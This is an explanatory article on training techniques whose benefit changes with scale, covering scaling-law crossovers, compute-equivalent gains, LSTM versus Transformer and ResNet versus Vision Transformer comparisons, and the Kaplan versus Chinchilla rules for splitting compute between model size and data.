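# Training techniques that pay off only at large scale, and what they mean for forecasts of algorithmic progress

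## How a method can lose at small scale and win at large scale

Some AI training techniques look useless in a small run but save most of the cost of a large one. Others work well in small runs, but their benefit shrinks as the runs grow. Because large runs are expensive, researchers try nearly all new ideas on small models first, so they can reject a good technique or keep a poor one even when they run the experiment correctly. Two curves with different slopes are enough to explain how this happens.

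Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip at about 10^15 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take that chip about thirty years. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

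The first and longest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers judge it by the pretraining loss, the model's average error on text held out from training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because people who begin a sentence the same way finish it differently. The part that no amount of training can remove is called the irreducible loss, and it depends on the text, not the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1.9 for a large collection of web pages, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

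The remaining loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory account, gives the best-known early result, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. The scaling exponent, 0.050, is so small that doubling the compute cuts the loss by only about 3.4%, and halving the loss would take a million times the compute. The law mattered because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could predict the results of an expensive run from a few cheap ones.

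Small exponents also mean that a slight improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Under the same law, a technique that lowers the loss by 5% has the same effect as using 2.8 times as much compute.

### Two scaling laws and their crossover

Suppose an older method and a newer one each follow a scaling law, with the same irreducible loss E:

older method: L = E + a·C^(−α)

newer method: L = E + b·C^(−β)

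Here L is the loss, C is training compute, α and β are the scaling exponents, and a and b are constants. On logarithmic axes, L − E against C is a straight line for each method. The exponent sets how steeply the line falls, and the constant sets its height. If b is larger than a and β is larger than α, the newer method starts out worse but improves faster as compute grows.

Researchers usually express the difference between two such lines as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the older method needs to match the newer one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues calculated a single gain for each technique, at whatever scale its inventors had used. Gundlach and colleagues made the gain a function of compute, f(C), such that the newer method with compute C/f(C) performs as well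 as the older method with compute C.

The function follows from the two laws in a few lines. Let the older method spend C, and let the newer one reach the same loss with C′. The irreducible loss cancels:

a·C^(−α) = b·C′^(−β)

Solving for the newer method's compute gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

and dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

A gain of 4 means that the newer method needs a quarter of the compute. A gain of 1/4 means that it needs four times as much. The crossover point C* is the compute at which the gain equals exactly 1:

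C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

Below C* the older method is the better choice, and above it the newer one is (as long as β is the larger exponent).

In an invented example, α = 0.08, β = 0.10, and the lines cross at 10^18 FLOP, where the loss is 1.00 above the irreducible level. The gain is then (C/10^18)^0.2, which rises by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Older method's compute (FLOP) | Compute the newer method needs for the same loss | Gain | Loss above E if both spend the amount in the first column (older / newer) |
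|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 0.25 | 1.74 / 2.00 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 4 | 0.58 / 0.50 |
| 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 16 | 0.33 / 0.25 |

At 10^15 FLOP, the newer method loses badly to the older one. At 10^16 it still needs two and a half times as much compute. The only sign that it might eventually win is that the gap has narrowed, which is a weak argument for a bigger budget. The crossover is also hard to locate from small-scale runs. Because the exponents are so close together, the formula raises the ratio b/a to the fiftieth power, so a 10% larger b would move the crossover up more than a hundredfold.

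The exponents in the example are realistic. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for an older kind of network and 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. But the Transformer was already ahead in the smallest runs, and the researchers raise a full reversal, from worse to better, only as a possibility. Documented reversals seem to be rarer than modest gains that grow with scale, perhaps partly because few people pay to scale up a method that has lost at small scale.

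Autoregressive language models, the standard kind, predict each token from those before it, while masked diffusion models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a passage. An early study found that diffusion models needed 16 times the compute to do equally well on fresh text, though *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) has since lowered that figure substantially. When text is scarce and training has to repeat it, diffusion models can win with enough compute. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that repeated text stays nearly as useful as new text for about 4 passes in autoregressive models and for up to 100 in diffusion models. The paper gives a formula for the compute beyond which diffusion wins, which depends on the amount of unique text. A crossover point is therefore specific to the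 two methods and the conditions under which they are compared, and changing the data supply can move it or create it.

Two cautions apply to published gains. First, f(C) takes the older method's compute as its input, whereas Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's compute. In the invented example, the gain is 16 for an older-method run of 10^24 FLOP and 32 for a newer-method run of the same size. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different points on the same two lines. Second, the derivation assumes that both methods approach the same floor. If the older method levels off at a loss that the newer one can beat, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and the gain is undefined. This problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts at a task. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that methods have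 different performance ceilings, and that a method ahead on a small budget can end up behind on a large one.

### Constant, growing, shrinking and threshold gains

When the two exponents are equal, compute drops out of the formula and the gain is the same at every scale. Such a technique is scale-invariant, and one well-run test at any size is enough to measure its gain. For example, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that making a standard Transformer deeper relative to its width gave a gain of about 1.08 in both small and large runs.

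They also measured a gain that grows with compute. Partway through training, they copied the network's middle layers and stacked the copies, making the model deeper. A standard Transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the result at 10^18 FLOP, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. Fits on a related dataset project a 2.7-fold gain at 10^25. A test run at eight times the largest compute used in fitting did slightly better than the curve predicted, which is good evidence for the trend up to about 10^21, but the projection extends nearly four orders of magnitude further. Still, a technique worth 30% in a small experiment could plausibly be worth far more in a frontier run, and researchers couldn't tell that from the small experiment alone.

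A newer method's gains shrink with scale when it has the smaller exponent, and it can end up worse than the method it replaced. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten network designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, including the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced. At the smallest size its loss was 2.45, against 2.47 for the ordinary Transformer. At the largest it was 1.55 against 1.49, even though the Evolved Transformer used more computation per pass at both sizes. Tay and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps instead of tuning each for its compute budget, so their figures show that the ranking changed but don't give a clean gain function. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing the same pattern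 in innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Some techniques do nothing until a model reaches a certain size, a pattern that a single pair of power laws cannot produce. Reinforcement learning is the most likely example. It strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says such methods are likely to depend strongly on scale, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Davidson and colleagues noticed that many of the techniques they reviewed began to work only in sufficiently large models.

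A technique is scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute, in either direction. The gain also depends on the reference algorithm, which is the older method used for comparison. If we add a third method to the invented example, one that needs half the newer method's compute at every scale, its gain over the newer method is always 2. Its gain over the oldest method is 8 when the oldest method uses 10^21 FLOP and 32 when it uses 10^24. If developers adopted this third method and then only built bigger models, someone using the oldest method as the reference would record a fourfold improvement in algorithms over a period in which nobody had invented anything.

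### Effective compute

In this literature, algorithmic progress means improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given performance with less training compute. To combine it with growth in hardware, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If today's methods are ten times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 10^24 FLOP today counts as 10^25 in that year's terms. *GATE* uses effective compute, with one efficiency number at each date for runs of all sizes. Under this assumption, a better algorithm shifts the whole line sideways on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, without changing its slope.

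A scale-dependent technique changes the slope too, so a single multiplier measured at one scale is too low for larger runs and too high for smaller ones. Suppose a forecaster tests the newer method from the invented example in a run of 10^21 FLOP. It matches an older-method run 5.6 times as large, so the forecaster uses 5.6 as the multiplier. The forecaster would then count a run of 10^24 FLOP as equivalent to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the older method, but the two scaling laws put it at 3.2 × 10^25. A run of 10^15 FLOP would count as 5.6 × 10^15, about thirty times too much, because the newer method is worse than the older one at that size.

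Modelers know about the problem. *GATE* lists as a limitation that its single measure of efficiency misses differences across scales of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress by assuming that the line shifts without changing slope. It leaves changes in slope to future work because it lacks data on models of very different sizes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a fuller accounting would include scale dependence.

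Forecasters usually multiply expected growth in compute by a yearly rate of algorithmic improvement, treating the two as independent. If much of the past improvement came from running a few scale-dependent techniques with ever more compute, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and these forecasts would be too high.

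## The Transformer against older networks, in language and in images

The most closely studied gain of this kind came in the years around 2017, when language researchers replaced the LSTM with the Transformer. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, dates from 1997 and was for years the standard network for text and speech. Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. A few years later, Transformers also challenged the established networks for image recognition, but there the older design later closed most of the performance gap.

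### How each network processes a sequence

An LSTM is a recurrent network. It takes tokens one at a time, in order, and after each one it updates a fixed-length list of numbers called its state. The state is all it retains of the text so far. It has two parts, a memory c and an output h, and the standard update at token t is

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · z(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

with every product taken entry by entry. Here z(t) is new content, which the network computes from the current token and the previous output. The gates f, i and o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Where an entry of f is close to 1 and the matching entry of i is close to 0, the old memory passes through almost unchanged. Where f is close to 0, the old memory disappears. The network predicts the next token from h.

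A Transformer keeps a separate record for every token. In each layer it computes three lists for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token t, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

y(t) = w(t,1) · v(1) + … + w(t,t) · v(t), where w(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d)

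and d is the length of a key. This operation is called attention. It makes a name that appeared 900 tokens ago as easy to reach as the previous word. In an LSTM, information about that name has to survive 900 successive updates, and the training signal that would teach the network to preserve it has to travel back through the same 900 steps.

The two networks also differ in how much information they can store about earlier tokens. An LSTM of width 256 carries 512 numbers from one token to the next, however long the text is. A Transformer of the same width stores 65,536 numbers per layer after 128 tokens, and that total grows with every token. Longer contexts should therefore favor the Transformer. Larger models should favor it too, because an LSTM's parameters grow with the square of its width while its state grows only in proportion to the width, so quadrupling the parameters only doubles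 the state. Gonzalez and Dao (2026) found in *M²RNN* that state size is what limits recurrent networks of this general type in language modeling.

The argument about data is more speculative. An inductive bias is an assumption that a network's design imposes before training starts. An LSTM has an inductive bias toward recent tokens, which is usually sound for text, whereas a Transformer has to learn from examples which earlier tokens matter. A sound assumption helps when data is scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn it, but it can become a restriction when data is plentiful.

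A Transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length, while an LSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length. But a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. An LSTM has to finish one token before starting the next, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. Compute-equivalent gains count operations rather than time, so they don't capture this speed advantage, which in practice was a large part of the Transformer's appeal. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treated all the steps of a recurrent network as one system of equations and solved them together, running up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step method.

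### The MIT scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained three families of small networks on the same web text: single-layer LSTMs, Modern Transformers with current components, and Retro Transformers. The Retro Transformers used older versions of the activation function, layer normalization, position encoding, and the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All of them worked on passages of 128 tokens and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

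The best learning rate changes with model size, and a poor choice at one end of the range would change the slope of the fitted scaling law. The researchers therefore tested eight learning rates at each of eleven widths, in short runs on 5% of the recommended data. They fitted a curve to find the best rate at each width, then fitted a separate power law to those rates for each family. They then took the lowest loss at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upward, subtracted the irreducible loss, and fitted the scaling laws.

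The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the Modern Transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. With these exponents, the Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.9 with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Language models with either loss are very weak. At 5.3, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 200 tokens, and at 4.4, among 80.

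The gain from the switch, extended to the compute frontier (the training compute of notable models at a given date), is 77-fold for 2017 and 352-fold for 2023. The switch was the same in both years, and the 2023 gain is 4.6 times as large only because the training runs were larger.

Almost none of this growth seems to come from later refinements of the Transformer. The four newer components together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 and left the slope nearly unchanged, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093. Slight differences in tuning could easily produce that gap. If it is real, the gain grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute and would double over eight orders of magnitude.

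These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision, which puts the total for all algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360. Many commentators still quote the November 2025 version, which put it at 6,930, as does the abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the ICML 2026 conference website. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, relied on the earlier version when it argued that much of the measured progress was an artifact of one old switch, but that argument does not depend on which total is right.

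### Weak points in the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the six-operations rule, and GPT-4 took a hundred million times as much. Even the 29-fold gain probably relies on some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP by the same rule, and the fitted line does not reach a loss of 4.4 until near 8 × 10^17 FLOP.

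Over such distances, small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% narrower or wider, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. Their total for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860, with all of that variation coming from the LSTM-to-Transformer step. The statistical error on the exponents is small, at most 0.001, and the choice of irreducible loss makes little difference. The researchers expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning and data, which goodness-of-fit statistics don't capture.

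Tuning is the more serious worry for the LSTM. The Transformer's exponent fits the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found with the same method of splitting text into tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found 0.154, but with a different splitting method and other data. There is hardly any literature to check the LSTM's exponent against. Most of the LSTM's settings came from a 2017 recipe for a network of about 10 million parameters, and at least one was badly wrong for the new conditions. The recipe called for dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, and removing it cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers fixed that setting but might have missed others. For instance, the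 LSTM's training signal traveled back only 32 tokens at a time, a quarter of each passage, so the network had little chance to learn to retain information for longer.

A single layer is a reasonable choice at these sizes, since a two-layer LSTM did worse at every scale tested and had a lower exponent. But it is a strange choice for a network a million times larger, and nobody in 2023 would have spent a frontier budget on one enormously wide LSTM layer. The extrapolation scales up the LSTM recipe without adjustment, whereas the Transformer's depth grew along with its width. If deeper LSTMs do better than single-layer ones at larger sizes, as they plausibly would, the true gain at 2023 compute is smaller than 352.

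The short passages may instead understate the Transformer's advantage in real use, because with only 128 tokens of context it can make little use of its ability to look far back. They may still be long enough to yield sensible exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws (2026)* reproduced several standard results with two-layer Transformers and a context of 100 tokens, which is reassuring about the Transformer's line but isn't evidence about the LSTM's.

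It seems safe to conclude that the Transformer's gain over a 2017-style LSTM grew with scale in the range tested, and it probably kept growing some way beyond that range. The figure of 352 is accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

### Two earlier comparisons

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text with a context of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at each position. The LSTMs did as well as Transformers of the same size on tokens near the start of a passage, but fell behind on later ones. Their loss stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens of context, while the Transformers' loss kept improving to the end of the passage. This is the most direct evidence that the difference lies in the use of long contexts. It doesn't give a compute-equivalent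 gain, because Kaplan and colleagues matched the networks by parameter count, not training compute.

It also makes the MIT result a little surprising. On passages of 128 tokens, the two networks should perform similarly on most predictions, yet the gap was large and widening. Either the Transformer has some advantage besides long memory, or the MIT group's one-layer LSTM was weaker than the earlier LSTMs.

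In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021), working at Amazon, compared LSTMs and Transformers on speech. They trained the networks to predict the next few hundredths of a second of sound, using 23,000 hours of recordings of people talking to voice assistants. Both approached the same irreducible loss. The loss above that level fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, so halving it took 63.5 times as much compute with the LSTM and 33.7 times as much with the Transformer.

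The lines cross for speech, where LSTMs were better at small sizes and Droppo and Elibol expected the Transformer to overtake them as models grew. This is one of the few published examples of a Transformer that starts out behind. The fitted text laws also cross, but near 10^13 FLOP, far below any run in the MIT study. The gain grew more slowly in speech as well, by a factor of about 1.4 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, against 1.9 for text. The exponents aren't comparable because the two studies used different data and different measures of error. In both, however, the gain grows with compute, and the studies came from different groups with different LSTM recipes, so a simple tuning mistake is a less likely explanation for both results.

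### Recurrent networks after the LSTM

Recurrent networks have since become competitive again, which complicates the comparison. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can be trained in parallel and whose state is a matrix instead of a list, so it holds much more. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with a Transformer modeled on Meta's Llama 2 and found that the xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. They trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 100,000 times the compute of the MIT runs by the six-operations estimate.

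Much of the xLSTM's lead comes from using less computation per token. Beck and colleagues mostly used contexts of 8,192 tokens, where attention takes up a substantial share of a Transformer's computation. An xLSTM uses less there, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When the researchers plotted the best models by size instead of compute, the xLSTMs and Transformers fell close to a single line. This reverses part of the earlier argument, because a long context gives a Transformer more earlier tokens to draw on but also increases the computation for each training token. When models are compared by compute, that increase can outweigh the benefit.

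The xLSTM's developers ran the study themselves. They used one dataset, measured only loss, and compared the xLSTM with a plain Transformer that lacked the efficiency measures of later models. Average loss can hide poor predictions on the few tokens that depend on a detail thousands of words earlier, where a fixed-size state should do worst.

Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, stayed closer to the original LSTM. With their parallel method they trained adapted LSTMs of up to 7 billion parameters, and the largest reached a perplexity of 9.16, against 9.55 for a Transformer of about the same size. (Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better.) Mamba2, another modern recurrent network, did better than both, at 8.62. The LSTM's lead over the Transformer is only limited evidence for the old design, because the researchers simplified the LSTM's internal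 connections, placed it in a stack of layers borrowed from a Transformer, and added short convolutions and extra gates that their Transformer lacked. They also matched the models by size, not by compute.

These results do undermine the idea that recurrence itself scales badly. The MIT experiments compared the Transformer with a particular recipe from about 2017 and left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. That recipe is the right reference for measuring historical progress, because people actually used it. But the 352-fold figure then measures how far behind someone would have fallen by keeping that recipe for six years while everyone else moved on. Researchers who had spent those years improving recurrent networks would have closed a good part of that gap. Many of the newest designs combine recurrence with attention. Gonzalez and Dao, for example, alternated recurrent and attention layers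 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Its perplexity was 0.4 to 0.5 lower than that of a similar hybrid that used an established kind of recurrent layer.

### The Vision Transformer

For most of the 2010s, the standard network for images was the convolutional network. It applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, and each filter covers a few neighboring pixels. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right, both of which are true of nearly all photographs.

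In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of the image-specific structure built into convolutional networks. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and processes them the way a language Transformer processes words. It can combine information from any two patches from the first layer onward, and it has to learn from training that neighboring patches matter to each other.

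They pretrained it on three collections of labeled pictures: ImageNet (1.3 million), ImageNet-21k (14 million), and JFT-300M, an internal Google collection (about 300 million). After each pretraining, they trained the network further on ImageNet and tested how often its top answer was correct. They compared it with a very large ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, which some of the same researchers had trained on the same three collections.

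| Pretraining data | Images | Large ResNet | Vision Transformer, Base (86M parameters) | Vision Transformer, Large (307M) | Vision Transformer, Huge (632M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 81.3% | 77.9% | 76.5% | not reported |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 85.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 87.5% | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When pretrained on ImageNet alone, the Vision Transformers scored more than three percentage points below the ResNet, and the Large model did worse than the Base model. With 14 million images, the Vision Transformers and the ResNet were nearly level. With 300 million, the Huge model scored higher than the ResNet after only about a quarter of the pretraining time on the same type of chip. Tests at higher resolution raised the Huge model's score to 88.6%.

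The accuracy figures mix several differences, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also varied only the amount of data, pretraining on random subsets of JFT-300M with fixed settings. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a comparable ResNet with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. When they used all 300 million images and varied compute instead, the Vision Transformer needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same average performance, over the whole range they tested. Because the crossover depended on data, an experimenter with only ImageNet would have missed the advantage even with a lot of compute, though a little compute would have been enough to see it on a large dataset.

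Inductive bias explains this pattern well, and for images there is some evidence from inside the networks. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between the patches that each layer combined. In Vision Transformers pretrained on JFT-300M, some parts of the early layers had learned to focus on neighboring patches, much as a convolutional filter does. In large models trained on ImageNet alone, the early layers had not learned this. The networks that performed poorly therefore lacked the local focus that convolution builds in. This is a correlation, but it is more than anyone has shown for the LSTM, where the equivalent explanation, based on recent tokens, is still mostly an argument.

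### Two replies

After about two months, hundreds of millions of pictures no longer seemed necessary. In *Training Data-Efficient Image Transformers & Distillation Through Attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the Base model on ImageNet alone, keeping its architecture but changing the training recipe. They randomly cropped, recolored and blended the pictures, randomly skipped layers during training, and adjusted the optimizer's settings. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1% at the same resolution. The training took less than three days on one machine with eight chips.

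Their recipe supplied the missing inductive bias through training, so it did little to refute the inductive-bias explanation. A network trained on many different crops of the same cat learns that position doesn't matter, without any help from its architecture. Training the Transformer to imitate a convolutional network improved it further, and worked better than training it to imitate another Transformer. Still, the original comparison had made a gap of three or four points on ImageNet look like a property of the architecture, and a better recipe more than closed that gap. Better recipes helped convolutional networks too. *ResNet Strikes Back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised the standard small ResNet from about 76% to 80.4% without changing its design.

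The other reply concerned large-scale training, where the Vision Transformer had won. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind pretrained a newer family of convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss fell along a power law as compute grew, with no sign of a plateau. After further training on ImageNet, the best network reached 90.4% accuracy, about what others had reported for Vision Transformers with similar training budgets.

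The researchers compared their networks with published results instead of training both kinds side by side, so they could have missed a modest difference in efficiency. At those compute budgets, they would have been much less likely to miss an advantage that kept growing with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. The Vision Transformer's early advantage probably came partly from being compared with ResNets of an older design in 2020. By 2023, convolutional networks had benefited from three more years of work and a comparable compute budget.

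## How to divide compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget must decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on, and a poor choice can also waste compute, even if the network is good. By the six-operations estimate, training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Between 2020 and 2022, the best-known rule for this choice was almost right for small runs and increasingly wrong for larger ones. Correcting it brought a gain that grows with compute, without any change to the Transformer.

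### The two rules

In the same 2020 study that compared LSTMs with Transformers, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute, and the best amount of data grew as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. Porian and colleagues say the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By early 2022, the largest models had up to 530 billion parameters, but most had trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

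In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. Taking the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute gave an exponent of 0.50. Varying the model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets gave 0.49, and fitting a formula to all the results gave 0.46. Model size and data should therefore both grow roughly as the square root of compute, at around 20 tokens per parameter. This became known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports the same square-root growth in a reanalysis of their runs and in a second collection.

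When compute grows from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, the Kaplan rule makes the model about 830 times as large and the data 12 times as large. The Chinchilla rule makes each 100 times as large.

Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Some of that gain may have come from Chinchilla's newer optimizer and more precise storage of parameters during training, since those changes clearly lowered the loss in a smaller test. In a cleaner comparison, two models each used 10^21 FLOP. One had 4.74 billion parameters, as the Kaplan rule implied, and the other had 2.80 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

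### Why the penalty grows

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separates the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, here 1.69. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. The third is the loss due to limited data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger without spending more. The data must shrink by about 1%. The size term then falls by 0.34% of its value, and the data term rises by 0.28% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel:

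α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

When compute is divided optimally, the loss terms for model size (N) and data (D) stay in a fixed proportion as the compute budget C grows. Together with C = 6ND, this gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.45, and D ∝ C^0.55. Both terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.154).

Under the Kaplan rule, the size term falls as C^(−0.34 × 0.73) = C^(−0.248) and the data term as C^(−0.28 × 0.27) = C^(−0.076). The size term shrinks faster than necessary and soon hardly matters, so the data term, which shrinks only half as fast as it could, comes to make up nearly all of the remaining loss. Gundlach and colleagues used this formula to calculate the gain from switching rules, and the table applies their method to five budgets.

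| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan rule: parameters / tokens | Best split under the formula: parameters / tokens | Loss above E (Kaplan / best) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion / 12 billion | 0.64 billion / 26 billion | 0.94 / 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 7.7 billion / 22 billion | 1.8 billion / 91 billion | 0.70 / 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion / 40 billion | 5.2 billion / 320 billion | 0.54 / 0.45 | 3.4 |
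| 10^23 | 220 billion / 75 billion | 15 billion / 1.1 trillion | 0.43 / 0.32 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion / 140 billion | 41 billion / 4.0 trillion | 0.34 / 0.22 | 18 |

The formula favors data slightly more than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter does. A developer who kept to the Chinchilla rule would still gain about fifteenfold at 10^24 FLOP.

Small mistakes in the split barely raise the loss, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. At 10^20 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model more than twice the best size, yet the loss above E is only 3% higher. Kaplan and colleagues also found that models somewhat larger or smaller than the best size needed little extra compute. But the size error nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in budget, and at 10^24 FLOP the model is 29 times too large.

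Both rules use the same constants α and β, so this gain differs from the one between two networks with different scaling exponents. There is no crossover, because no split can beat the best one. The gain is exactly 1 near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the two splits coincide, and rises at smaller and larger budgets. On logarithmic axes, the Kaplan rule's loss above E follows a curve that flattens as the budget grows.

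### How large the gain was

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that dividing compute better between model size and data gives a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 compute frontier, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is far less than the 352-fold gain they calculate for replacing the LSTM, but it is still about a sixth of all the progress they count, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The figure depends heavily on the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published fit described them poorly. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list the corrected constants as E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the gain is about 2.4 at 2023 compute and 8 at 10^24 FLOP.

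It is also unclear what model size the Kaplan rule prescribes. Hoffmann and colleagues took it to mean 4.68 billion parameters at 10^21 FLOP, whereas the version in the table gives 7.7 billion. The difference apparently comes from a factor of two in compute that Kaplan's group allowed for training with large batches (a batch is the group of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters). Using both the smaller models and the corrected constants reduces the gain to about 1.5 at 2023 compute and 4 at 10^24 FLOP, so it still grows with scale, but more modestly.

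The formula is also least reliable when model size and data are far out of balance, where *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that its predicted loss is off by up to several percent. The formula treats the effects of model size and data as independent, but increasing both together helps more than it predicts. The Kaplan rule gives an extremely lopsided split at 10^24 FLOP, with about one token for every eight parameters.

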